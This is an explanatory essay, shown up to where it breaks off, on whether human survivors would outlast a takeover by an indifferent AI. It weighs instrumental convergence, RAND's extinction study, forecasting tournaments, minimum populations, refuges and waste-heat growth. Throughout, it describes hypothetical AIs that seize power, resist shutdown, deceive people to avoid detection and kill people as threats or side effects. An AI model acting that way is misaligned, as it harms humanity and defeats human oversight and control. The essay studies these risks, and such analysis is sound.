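# Whether human adaptability matters if an indifferent AI would still remove survivors

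## The two ways an indifferent AI could end humanity

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems seize effectively all power from humans, against their developers' intentions. Writers disagree about whether anyone would survive one. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years above 10%, as Franzen reported in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). A common reason for giving a lower figure is that humans are numerous, scattered and good at adapting. The usual reply is that an AI with no interest in humans would kill the survivors anyway, on purpose or by accident.

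Ten years after an AI takeover, a few hundred thousand people might still be alive, fishing off remote islands, herding goats in the Sahara, or growing potatoes in mountain valleys. Would they be safe if the AI controlled everything else but had so far left them alone?

Several teams in a 2022 forecasting tournament thought that people in remote places would survive. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, published the teams' reasoning. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara and about ten thousand more belong to tribes that have no contact with the outside world. Another argued that even an AI at war with humanity would leave people in remote parts of Papua New Guinea alone, just as it would not bother to exterminate the world's raccoons, because neither poses much of a threat to it. In a 2025 opinion piece for Scientific American,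 *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer also argued that wiping out humanity would not be easy.

*Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on the website AISafety.info, agrees that an AI might see no threat in remote populations, but argues that those people would still share a planet with an industrial base that keeps growing exponentially. The two sides are therefore partly addressing different questions. The forecasters mostly explain why nobody would hunt the survivors, while the article explains how industrial growth would kill them even if nobody did.

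### What indifference and takeover mean

An indifferent AI gives human lives no weight, for or against, and acts only on other goals. It neither hates people nor is even slightly fond of them. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), states that "The issue is not malice, but indifference." Another page, *Can the AI be satisfied*, offers chimpanzees as a comparison. Hardly anyone wishes them harm, but both species of chimpanzee are endangered because people want the land they live on and the wood that grows there.

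Chimpanzees are endangered but not extinct, and some humans work hard to protect them. Nothing in a fully indifferent AI would protect humans in the same way, so humans would be worse off than chimpanzees are.

The most careful definition of AI takeover comes from Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. It requires that the AIs act egregiously against their developers' intentions and that no other group of humans controls them. It excludes cases where the AIs gain power through deals with humans that the AIs largely honour. A dictator's use of an obedient AI army therefore doesn't count as a takeover, however many people the dictator kills.

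An AI could take power without being secure in it. Greenblatt considers AIs that take over without becoming totally dominant, so humans still pose a slight threat. A dominant AI is so far ahead that humans cannot endanger its position without help. Survivors of the same size and skill could therefore matter to the weaker kind of AI but not be worth the dominant one's attention.

### Why almost any goal leads to resources and security

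Nobody can list in advance the goals a future AI will have. Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that intelligence hardly constrains them, so a very capable AI could care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He argued that we can still make predictions about such an AI because some intermediate aims help with nearly every final goal. This is the instrumental convergence thesis, and the two aims that matter here are staying in existence and getting resources.

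The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made the case earlier in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which describes drives as tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI will have "unless explicitly counteracted". A conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), illustrates them with a robot that only wants to play chess. The robot will try to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it can't play chess while off, which is a very bad outcome by its own standard. It will also try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter, because more of each allows more or better chess. Its goal doesn't include avoiding harm to others. The robot doesn't need to fear death or be greedy to do any of this. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and remarked that people have no drive to file their tax returns, though filing them helps with many other goals.

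Even an AI with modest goals might never stop using resources. Bostrom gave the example of an AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could spend more resources on checking the count, and then on checking the check. Each round is worth less than the one before, but the AI will keep going if it has nothing better to do with the resources. Similarly, an AI that cares only about one small region of space could use the rest of the universe to defend that region. *Can the AI be satisfied* adds that an AI trained by present methods would probably have many goals, and that a single insatiable one would be enough to keep it using resources.

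These examples show that such an AI could keep wanting more resources, but not that it would want them urgently or that every AI would chase tiny gains forever. Greenblatt allows that some AIs may not want rapid industrial expansion, perhaps because they dislike change. This possibility matters less if several AIs hold power, because one that wants to expand will do so unless the others stop it or reach an agreement with it. Bostrom also made exceptions for agents that lack the technology to gather resources easily and for agents that face equally strong rivals.

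Resources and security also reinforce each other. As Bostrom noted, an AI can use extra matter and energy to build backup systems and perimeter defences, so even an AI whose only goal was its own safety would have a use for more material. In the paper's conclusion, he remarks that an AI would have reason to acquire unlimited resources and eliminate threats, and adds in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." In *Superintelligence* (2014), he moved the footnote into the main text of chapter 8, "Is the default outcome doom?".

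The words "might" and "certainly" in that sentence are precise. People are made of matter and occupy land whatever they do, but whether they are a threat depends on what they can do and how strong the AI is.

In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, Agar (2016) replied that Bostrom had shown only that people could do little to stop a superintelligence if it formed the goal of making humanity extinct. Agar argued that this gives no reason to expect such a goal to arise, and thought that ordinary progress in AI would probably prevent it. This reply concerns how likely the bad case is, while the dispute about survivors assumes that an indifferent AI is already in power. Agar's argument also covers only part of the danger in that case, since an AI can make the Earth unlivable without having human extinction as a goal.

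### Side-effect extinction and threat removal

Side-effect extinction means everyone dies because the AI's activities make the Earth unlivable, though no one's death was a goal. None of the following mechanisms requires the AI to locate survivors. Greenblatt mentions boiling oceans and an AI that takes the biosphere apart for energy and material. AISafety.info adds waste heat from data centres, power plants and factories that cover the land. In the tournament, one team imagined an AI that lowers the air's oxygen content to stop metal from corroding, and another imagined an AI that cools the planet because computers run better in the cold.

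Some forecasters objected that an AI would have little reason to bother with the Earth because space holds far more resources. Nate Soares replies in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that an indifferent AI can take both the Sun and the biosphere. It would take the biosphere's energy if that energy were worth more than the resources needed to collect it. Enclosing the Sun to capture its output would also freeze the biosphere. *Can the AI be satisfied* points out that even an AI that wants only a few solar systems still has to build its first factories and launchers on Earth.

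Threat removal means that the AI deliberately kills survivors because of what they might do later. The reason usually given is that people who have built one superintelligence might build another that could contest the first one's control. Some tournament forecasters had a simpler motive in mind, which was to stop humans from trying to shut the AI down. Neither requires ill will, since the AI treats the survivors as a risk and killing them is one way to lower it.

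Writers on AI takeover discuss some causes of death that fit neither of these descriptions. Greenblatt includes AIs that want to kill people or alter them beyond recognition, but such AIs are not indifferent. War between AIs is harder to classify. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in a comment on Soares's post that such conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, since an AI fighting an equal may need to grow fast or seize what humans have. If humans die as bystanders, their extinction is still a side effect, but the AI has a more urgent motive for the actions that cause it.

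Adaptability, meaning people's capacity to stay alive by moving, sheltering and finding other food, helps against a changing climate or failing harvests, at least until conditions become too severe for any shelter. But it could do harm if an AI is removing threats. A group that can restore a power supply and run machine tools is better at staying alive than a group of foragers, and it also poses more of a threat to the AI. AISafety.info hints at this when it says that remote people would pose no threat as long as they did not start rebuilding civilisation.

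### Why refuting one route leaves the other standing

Soares presents the argument from resources as enough by itself, then adds the danger of a rival AI as an additional reason. He calls the outcome "overdetermined", meaning that it has more than one cause and each would be enough alone, so removing one would not prevent it.

A forecaster can put this as simple arithmetic. Let *s* be the probability that side effects kill everyone, and let *r* be the probability that the AI kills the survivors in cases where side effects would have spared them. Then

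P(survival) = (1 − *s*) × (1 − *r*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *s* = 0.6 and *r* = 0.3. The probability of survival is then 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%. If the raccoon argument is completely right and no AI would ever bother to hunt remote villagers, *r* falls to zero, but the probability of survival rises only to 40%. If *s* is close to 1, as Soares believes for a fully indifferent AI, the raccoon argument barely raises the probability of survival.

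However, the formula does not make up for weak arguments that each route is likely. If *s* and *r* are both 0.1, the chance of survival is 81%, so extinction is not overdetermined. Someone who thinks each route is improbable can consistently expect survivors, but they need to argue against both routes, not just one.

Both routes also depend on the AI being indifferent. A small motive to spare people, whether from the AI's own values or from trade with someone who wants humans alive, could lower both *s* and *r*. This was the main complaint that Christiano and Carl Shulman, another AI risk researcher, raised in the comments. Soares replied several times, with some exasperation, that the post covers only an AI that does not care at all, and that whether AIs will be like that needs a separate argument.

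### What counts as survival

Suppose the few hundred thousand people in the opening example die out 50 years after the takeover. The best-known forecasts and the most detailed analysis would differ on whether this counts as human survival.

Tournament participants estimated the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The median answer for 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with a strong record on shorter-range questions) and 3% among AI experts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did little to change either group's forecasts. These forecasts include the possibility that no takeover happens, so they cannot serve as estimates of what would happen after one.

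Greenblatt counts an outcome as extinction only if every human dies as a result of the takeover and within 300 years of it. He counts people as still alive if the AI copies them into computers with their consent, but as dead if it rewires them against their will into someone quite different.

The two standards differ over how many people must be left and over when to look, and the disagreements run in both directions.

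| What happens | Tournament question for 2100 | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover in 2060; 200,000 people hold out and the last die in 2110 | Not extinct | Extinct |
| Takeover in 2040; 200,000 people hold out and the last die in 2090 | Extinct | Extinct |
| Takeover in 2060; 3,000 people remain and their descendants live on indefinitely | Extinct | Not extinct |
| Takeover in 2060; 200,000 people hold out and the last die in 2410 | Not extinct | Not extinct |

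The survivors in the top two rows have the same fate, and the tournament scores the rows differently only because of when it happens. The choice of end date can also change real forecasts. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters who assumed human-level AI by 2070 put the risk of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The experts' figure rose only from 6% to 7%. Part of any such rise may come from AIs that become dangerous late, which the survey does not separate from slow deaths after an early takeover.

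Keeping 200,000 people alive for 50 years is worth a great deal to someone who stocks a refuge, however the outcome is scored. But with a cutoff of 2100, a delayed extinction can be counted as survival, so the 300-year standard suits this dispute better. It also drops the 5,000-person minimum, which is an improvement because a smaller group might still recover.

Whether the people on the islands and in the valleys meet that standard depends on five questions. The order matters because each question assumes a particular answer to the one before it.

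1. Who stays alive if the AI does not pursue them?
2. Does the damage to the Earth stop while it is still habitable?
3. If it does, could the survivors threaten the AI, alone or by building a rival?
4. What would it cost the AI to kill them, compared with watching or ignoring them?
5. Is the AI fully indifferent, or does it have some small motive to spare them?

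## Estimating who survives when no one pursues them

People can outlive every institution they depend on, so a catastrophe that ends civilisation need not end the species. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue from this in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that anyone who predicts extinction has to identify a further mechanism that would kill the survivors and explain why they could not adapt to it. Humans live in many places, and some rely far less than others on power grids and trade, so an AI that wrecked every global institution would not kill everyone by doing that alone.

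The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, looked for one. In May 2025 it published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer and his colleagues Lathrop and Moon. Vermeer's Scientific American article briefly describes the same work.

### RAND's three scenarios

The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. As Vermeer puts it, humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for an AI to wipe out with any tool it might have. The researchers then tried to disprove this hypothesis by asking whether an AI that set out to kill everyone could succeed with nuclear war, pathogens or geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate). They did not ask whether an AI would try, and they did not count a collapse that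 left survivors as extinction.

The test is hard for the hypothesis to pass because it assumes the AI has the motive. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, but three failed scenarios would not prove it, because an AI might have a fourth method that nobody considered.

The nine nuclear-armed countries have more than 12,000 warheads. Vermeer argues that even if an AI launched them all, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter (the cold that follows when smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight). There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

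RAND could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk and could not rule them out, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, which quotes the report at length. The main obstacle to extinction was that communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to reach each of them separately.

Geoengineering gave the most troubling result. In Vermeer's account, ordinary warming from carbon dioxide would not kill everyone, because people would move, to the poles if they had to. But some industrial gases trap far more heat and stay in the air for centuries, and enough of them would leave people nowhere on Earth to live. The report called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though it said AI's part in causing it was unclear.

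The study therefore doesn't prove that humans are too adaptable to wipe out, although some people cite it as proof. One scenario failed to refute the hypothesis, one was inconclusive, and one may have refuted it. Adaptability worked well against hazards that spare some places, such as fallout that misses some valleys or warming that doesn't reach the poles, but it didn't help against heat that reached everywhere.

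### What a 99.99 percent death toll leaves

Vermeer illustrates how hard extinction is with a disease that kills 99.99% of people. The world has about 8.2 billion people, and one in 10,000 of them would live:

8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000.

A death rate of 99.9999% would still leave 8,200 people. In the forecasting tournament, extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors, so a catastrophe would have to kill about 99.99994% of humanity to qualify.

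Several tournament teams based their case on this. One called it incredibly difficult to kill all but 5,000 people, and concluded that an AI would have to be focused on causing extinction to do it. Another pointed to the logistics of killing about eight billion people in the 78 years then left before 2100. A third argued that one isolated, uncontacted tribe would be enough for humanity to survive the worst imaginable bioweapon. This last claim goes too far, because all the world's uncontacted tribes together have only about ten thousand members, and a single tribe would almost certainly fall below the tournament's threshold of 5,000 survivors.

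The arithmetic above also treats everyone as equally exposed, which makes it too pessimistic in one way. Let *N* be the world's population, *u* the share of people the disease never reaches, and *L* the share of the others whom it kills. Then

survivors = *N* × [*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *L*)].

If the disease reaches everyone, *u* is zero and 820,000 people live, as before. But if one person in a thousand escapes exposure, about nine million people survive, and 8.2 million of them would survive even if the disease killed everyone it reached. Isolation protects far more people in this example than luck or immunity does, which is why RAND's pathogen scenario depended on whether the AI could reach isolated groups.

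The reason people survive matters as well as the number who do. If 820,000 people live because they resist a disease, they will be scattered almost at random, with two in a town of 20,000 and about 500 in a city of five million. Most would be without family, and few would know how to farm. People who survive because they are isolated would be whole villages that still have their animals, tools and skills. A forecaster who expects scattered survivors should ask whether they could find each other before accidents and hunger killed more of them.

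Food, at least, would be plentiful at first. If one person in 10,000 survives, the food the world now eats in one day would last the survivors 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Much of it would rot, and much of the rest would sit in warehouses far from the survivors. Still, the remaining food would last a small group long enough to learn to farm, while a population of millions would run out too soon.

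The median answers of the tournament's forecasters allow a rough estimate of how much weight they gave to dispersal. They defined an AI catastrophe as one in which AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Superforecasters put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38%, a ratio of about 18%. The AI experts' medians were 12% and 3%, a ratio of 25%. For catastrophes of every kind, *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports medians for catastrophe and extinction of 9% and 1% among superforecasters, a ratio of 11%, and 20% and 6% among experts, a ratio of 30%.

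The group most impressed by human dispersal apparently still expected roughly one AI catastrophe in six to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. That figure is a ratio of two medians, not anyone's actual conditional forecast, and many of the catastrophes in question involve no takeover. Both groups also underestimated AI progress. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that AI went on to achieve. That error should lower confidence in any claim that people living in the Sahara would be too difficult for a future AI to reach.

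### How many people a population needs

Vermeer estimates that reviving the species would take at least a few thousand people. Other estimates range from under a hundred to several thousand, largely because researchers were answering different questions.

The lowest population thresholds concern inbreeding. The Conversation's *Even if you were the last rhino on Earth* explains the "50/500 rule", which conservation biologists often use. Under this rule, a population needs an effective size of at least 50 to avoid the harm that inbreeding does to health and fertility, and about 500 to keep its ability to evolve as conditions change. Effective size is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety at the same rate. It is usually well below the headcount, because children and old people do not reproduce and some adults have no children.

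A population with effective size *Nₑ* loses a fraction 1/(2*Nₑ*) of its genetic variety each generation, according to a standard formula in genetics. For *Nₑ* = 50 this is 1%. The 300 years of Greenblatt's standard span about twelve generations, after which the population would keep 0.99¹², or 89%, of its variety. Inbreeding is therefore unlikely to wipe out a group of several hundred people in that time. A failed harvest, an epidemic, or a generation in which few girls are born would be a greater danger.

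In *Minimum founding populations for the first peopling of Sahul* (2019), Bradshaw and colleagues estimated how many people must have crossed the sea to found a lasting population in Sahul, the Ice Age continent that joined Australia to New Guinea. They simulated births and deaths at each age, using rates from hunter-gatherer societies, and let chance vary the results. A founding group of 1,300 to 1,550 people kept the risk of dying out, or of shrinking too far to recover, to about one in ten. The founders could all have arrived at once, or in separate voyages of at least 130 people over 700 to 900 years.

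The second option is encouraging for scattered survivors, because it means small groups can succeed if others join them later. But the groups need contact, since ten bands of 130 people who never meet are not equivalent to one population of 1,300.

Cameron Smith, an anthropologist at Portland State University, has given answers that seem to conflict. Smith told Live Science that a population in the low hundreds could probably survive for many centuries, as many such populations have. But *World ships* (2020), which compares estimates, reports that Smith prefers a far larger crew for a starship voyage lasting generations. The paper notes that human groups have normally belonged to networks of thousands, and that natural vertebrate populations number around 7,500. John Moore, another anthropologist, had proposed a much smaller crew because small human groups have generally done well.

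The disagreement stems from how much land people have. Small groups in the past could walk away from a local disaster, and if one group died out, others survived elsewhere. People on a starship have nowhere else to go, or no "geographical reserve", as *World ships* puts it. A few hundred people in a mountain valley fit Moore's case if the next valley is also habitable; otherwise, they are more like people on a starship. The minimum population therefore rises as the habitable area shrinks, so planners can't rely on one fixed number. An AI that takes over or damages land could raise the minimum without harming the survivors directly.

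The same reasoning shows how far extra refuges help. Suppose there are *k* refuges, each with a probability *q* of failing for its own reasons, and a probability *c* that something destroys them all together. Then

P(all fail) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*qᵏ*.

If ten refuges each have an independent 50% chance of failing, the chance that all of them fail is only about 0.1%. Adding a 20% chance of a shared disaster that destroys every refuge raises the total to about 20.1%, and an eleventh refuge would then lower it by only about 0.04 percentage points. Dispersal therefore protects survivors very well against separate local failures but adds almost no protection against a shared disaster.

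### What past survival can tell us

*Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul* estimates that people may have spread across the whole continent in as few as 4,370 to 5,600 years, adapting to rainforest, desert, grassland and alpine country. They did this without metal or crops, so a band of survivors with books and steel tools would have considerable advantages over them.

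Our ancestors may also have come close to extinction. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Our Human Ancestors Very Nearly Went Extinct 900,000 Years Ago, Genetics Suggest*, a team led by Chinese geneticists analysed the genomes of more than 3,000 living people and inferred that the ancestral population shrank severely about 900,000 years ago. If they are right, a small population can last a very long time and still recover. Ragsdale, a geneticist who commented on the work, wanted to see whether other methods would give the same result.

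This record has a bias that more research cannot remove. Only a species that has survived everything so far can look back on its past, so a clean record is weaker evidence about the next danger than it seems. The record also contains nothing that resembles an AI takeover. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, warns that some past cataclysms might have wiped humans out had they happened today.

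Recovery would in any case be slow. A population growing by 1% a year, which is fast for people without modern medicine, multiplies about twentyfold in 300 years. At that rate, 5,000 survivors would become about 100,000, and 820,000 would become about 16 million. Ordinary disasters would continue during those centuries, and the RAND report points out that a much smaller humanity would be less able to withstand them. For that reason, it allows for a high risk of extinction even with a viable population.

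### Where survivors could live and what they could eat

Someone planning refuges can draw on *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 152 documents about which places would best withstand a global catastrophe. The review covers sudden losses of sunlight, collapses of infrastructure, and pandemics. It does not include AI takeover, though an AI could cause any of the three.

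Nowhere on Earth proved to be a complete refuge. Australia came up most often as resilient, and only Australia, New Zealand and Japan had evidence in their favour for all three kinds of catastrophe. The ranking partly reflects which countries researchers have studied, since a small group has written many of the papers on Australia and New Zealand. Even these countries depend on imports of fuel, medicine and fertiliser.

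There is some evidence that isolation helps people survive disasters. During Covid-19, islands had about 65 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194 elsewhere. But features that help in one disaster can hurt in another. An island that can close its borders to a pandemic is far from help when its power grid fails. A large industrial base makes it easier to produce emergency food when sunlight is reduced, but harder to cope without electricity.

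Jehn and colleagues ask how well a society would keep working, which is a much higher standard than avoiding extinction. Vanuatu and the Solomon Islands score poorly on manufacturing and could not keep an industrial society going without trade, but they grow more food than they need, and their people could go back to traditional ways of life. Farmers who use little fertiliser or pesticide should also harvest about as much after an infrastructure collapse as they do now. If the aim is only for some humans to survive, such places might do better than a rich country with a fragile supply chain.

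Studies of food supply need the same care. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* notes that climate models favour island nations in the Southern Hemisphere after a nuclear war. But *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* finds that New Zealand's frost-resistant crops, at present production levels, could not feed all its citizens in that situation. The shortfall would be a national tragedy, but it doesn't imply that everyone would starve. If the country's farms could support only one in a hundred of its about five million people, that would still be 50,000, ten times the tournament's extinction line.

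The shortfall is also partly avoidable. New Zealand could grow more of these crops in advance, build greenhouses, or keep livestock on frost-tolerant grasses. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* finds that low-cost foods made with existing technology could provide an adequate diet even in a severe nuclear winter. Without preparation, the collapse of farming would bring mass starvation. Jehn and colleagues cite a proposal by Maher and Baum to keep reserves in mountains near the equator, such as the Andes around La Paz. These sites lose less sunlight than most places and are out of reach of tsunamis.

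This evidence supports a confident estimate of survival after a single disaster of a familiar kind. If an AI triggered a nuclear war and then paid no further attention to humans, many thousands of people would very probably live, and preparation could raise the number to millions or more. A takeover is different because the AI and its industry are still there afterwards.

### How a takeover changes RAND's four requirements

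RAND concluded that an AI would fail to cause human extinction if it lacked any one of four things. It was describing an AI that has to overcome a working human civilisation. Most of these requirements look different after a dominant AI has taken over.

| RAND's requirement | While humans hold power | After takeover by a dominant, indifferent AI |
|---|---|---|
| An objective to cause human extinction | Necessary in all three scenarios | Not a final goal, but killing could become a means to security; side effects do not require it |
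| Control over key physical systems | A major obstacle | Already met |
| Ability to operate without human maintainers | A major obstacle | Met only once machines can run and repair the AI's industry |
| Ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection | Necessary to stop people from intervening | Mostly unnecessary |

The third requirement gives people the most protection in the early years. RAND's researchers argued that if enough people died, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would therefore harm itself by killing them. It would also have to keep working after society collapsed to kill the remaining survivors. But this protection ends when robots can do the maintenance, and an AI trying to expand its industry would have good reason to make that happen.

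People on both sides tend to misread the first requirement. RAND's report states that extinction would not be plausible in its three scenarios "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". This seems to imply that people would be safe from an indifferent AI, because it would have no such intention.

The conclusion does not follow, because RAND's reason for thinking that geoengineering would require intention depends on humans being able to stop it. According to The Sociable, the researchers held that nobody could heat the planet on such a scale by accident, since the culprit would have to hide the work from human observers. An AI that already controls the world's industry has nobody to hide from, so it could change the atmosphere as a by-product of something else and face no pressure to stop. RAND's finding holds and is reassuring for the world it studied, but it is weak evidence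 about what happens after people lose the power to object.

### The Existential Risk Observatory's reply

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, attacked the study from another direction in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objected that RAND had asked how an AI could kill everyone outright, when conquerors seldom work that way. After German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam in 1940, the Netherlands surrendered with a population of nine million. The deaths that preceded surrender came to

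1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

of the population. A superior force only has to show its strength and disable enough of the resistance. Once an AI is in control, the Observatory argues, it can bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan", if it wants to.

One reader defended the RAND study, commenting that it had deliberately limited itself to techniques that could cause extinction, and that losing control does not make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. The second point is true of nuclear weapons as such, since a warhead does the same damage whoever launches it. But the obstacles in RAND's other scenarios were largely about time and interference. The AI had to avoid detection, keep functioning while society fell apart, and reach isolated communities before they could protect themselves. The Observatory replied that an AI in secure control would be in no hurry and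 could have billions of years.

So the reply shows that we cannot infer from the difficulty of killing eight billion people in one attack that an AI in power could not kill them over a century. It also weakens the tournament teams' logistical argument, which depended heavily on a deadline of 2100. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a later project by the tournament's organisers, people sceptical of AI risk and people worried about it remained about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of an existential catastrophe. They were closer on the chance that AI would have severe effects on humanity within the next thousand years, with median estimates of 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the worried group. That question covered large falls in population and widespread misery as well as extinction, so the figures are not extinction forecasts. But they suggest that some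 people who doubt a sudden catastrophe are much less confident about the long run.

The words "if desired" limit the Observatory's argument. Control would let an AI kill the survivors, but an indifferent AI would also need a reason to do so. The Rotterdam example even suggests that a ruler may spare people who pose no threat. The occupiers did not go on to kill all nine million Dutch people, because most of them were more useful alive or not worth the trouble. The Observatory cites historical genocides as proof that a ruler can destroy a population with simple technology, but those rulers wanted to, and their victims were usually within reach of the state. A goatherd in the Sahara is harder to find, and whether an AI would make the effort to find small groups depends on what it stands to gain.

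The reply therefore refutes the claim that humans are too numerous and scattered for an AI to kill. But the tournament team that compared remote villagers to raccoons was claiming that an AI would have no reason to kill them all, which the reply doesn't address.

### One blow or a growing industry

Neither RAND nor the Observatory examined the danger that AISafety.info raised, an industrial base that keeps expanding. RAND's scenarios begin with a sudden catastrophe or, at most, a short campaign. After a nuclear war, the soot clears over some years and sunlight returns. An epidemic ends when it runs out of people to infect. People who survive the worst period can expect conditions to improve, which is why food stores, remote valleys and small founding populations matter so much in the research on recovery.

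The geoengineering scenario comes closest to the other kind of danger, because its effects would last for centuries, but even there the AI stops once it has done enough. An AI that builds more factories and power plants every year might not stop, and the places that were safest at the start could later become uninhabitable even if the AI never targeted them. All the refuges would then face the same danger, the *c* in the formula above, so spreading people among more of them would hardly help. A ten-year food reserve is enough if farming becomes possible again in the eleventh year, but conditions could be worse by then than in the first year if the AI's industry is still growing.

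## Checking whether the damage to the Earth stops

Survivors of a passing disaster may have to adapt a great deal, but only by a fixed amount. If the worst conditions are eight times harsher than people can endure today, survivors who learn to endure eight times as much will live through them.

If industry keeps doubling, the damage keeps growing until it exceeds any fixed tolerance. Each doubling of what people can endure lets them survive one more doubling of industry, so people who can endure eight times as much as others outlast them by three doublings. According to *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, only something like the solar system's supply of matter and energy would limit the growth.

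### How much time adaptation buys

Let *I*₀ be the present size of the AI's industry and *T* its doubling time. After *t* years its size is

*I*(*t*) = *I*₀ × 2^(*t*/*T*).

Assume that the disruption people face is proportional to the industry's size. If people who do not adapt die when the industry reaches size *S*, they have *T* × log₂(*S*/*I*₀) years. People who can endure *k* times as much disruption die when it reaches *kS*, so they have *T* × log₂(*kS*/*I*₀) years. Subtracting one from the other gives

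delay = *T* × log₂(*k*).

A forecaster needs the starting size and the fatal size to estimate when the danger arrives, but both cancel out of the estimate of how much time extra endurance adds. Each doubling of tolerance adds one doubling time, so going from *k* = 50 to *k* = 100 gains no more time than going from 1 to 2, although it is presumably much harder. Slower growth helps far more. Doubling *T* has the same effect as squaring *k*, so people who could endure ten times as much would have to endure a hundred times as much to gain the same time as they would from doubling *T*.

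The formula also works for harm that builds up, such as a long-lived gas in the air, because the running total of something that grows exponentially soon grows at the same rate. If the AI's industry becomes cleaner as it grows, *T* should be the doubling time of the harm, not of the output. For example, if energy use rises only 50% each time output doubles, output must double 1.7 times for energy use to double once.

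Some kinds of harm limit how large *k* can be. For example, if factories spread over the land, one group of survivors might need half of it free while another can live on 1%. The second group needs one-fiftieth as much land, but the industry only has to grow from 50% of the land to 99% to displace them too, which takes less than one doubling.

### Waste heat

Machines eventually turn nearly all the energy they use into heat, and the Earth can shed more heat only by getting warmer. Waste heat is a good test of the formula because the relevant quantities are well known.

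Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put humanity's energy use at 633 exajoules a year, which is 2.0 × 10¹³ watts. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* gives a total of just over 600 exajoules for 2025, or about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, so the two agree closely. The Earth intercepts about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and reflects 30% of it, leaving 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts that it absorbs. The ratio of absorbed sunlight to human energy use is therefore about 6,000, and

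log₂(6,000) ≈ 12.6.

If energy use doubled 12.6 times and all of it came from sources that add heat, machines would heat the planet as much as the Sun does.

People would die well before that. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If machines add a fraction *x* to the heat from sunlight, the average surface temperature therefore rises from 288 kelvin (15 °C) today to roughly 288 × (1 + *x*)^¼ kelvin.

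| Added heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Energy use compared with today | Doublings from today | Approximate warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 times | 5.9 | 0.7 °C |
| 10% | 600 times | 9.2 | 7 °C |
| 100% | 6,000 times | 12.6 | 54 °C |

These temperatures leave out feedbacks that would worsen the warming, such as melting ice and extra water vapour, and the time the oceans take to heat up. The surface would reach the boiling point of water, which Nachtrieb and Smith call the Kelvin limit, one or two doublings after the last row. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) applies simple models to Earth-like planets whose inhabitants use more and more energy, and traces the damage from the first harm to living things through to the loss of liquid water.

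Enduring ten times more heat means moving down one row in the table. Suppose some people would die at 7 °C of warming, while others had shelters that could keep them alive at 54 °C of warming, when the world's average temperature would be 69 °C. Building those shelters would be an extraordinary feat of engineering, but they would protect people through only 3.3 more doublings of the heat.

How much energy use heats the Earth depends on the source. Solar panels on the ground add little heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway, though dark panels on pale desert sand absorb somewhat more. Fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion all add heat beyond what the Earth already absorbs from the sun. So does power beamed down from satellites, if they collect sunlight that would have missed the Earth.

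An AI that relied on ground-based solar power could still kill people by taking their land. Land receives about 180 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night. If panels covered all of it and converted a quarter of the light, they would supply a little over 300 times present energy use, which is 8.4 doublings. Energy use would reach that level slightly before the 9.2 doublings at which other sources would warm the planet by 7 °C. The choice of power source would mainly change how farmers and herders die, though people who live from fishing might last longer if the AI used solar panels.

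### How fast an AI's industry could double

With ordinary human growth, all this is centuries away. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated that if energy use kept growing at its historical rate, the Earth would reach boiling point in just over 400 years, according to UC San Diego. He meant this to show that such growth can't continue, not as a prediction.

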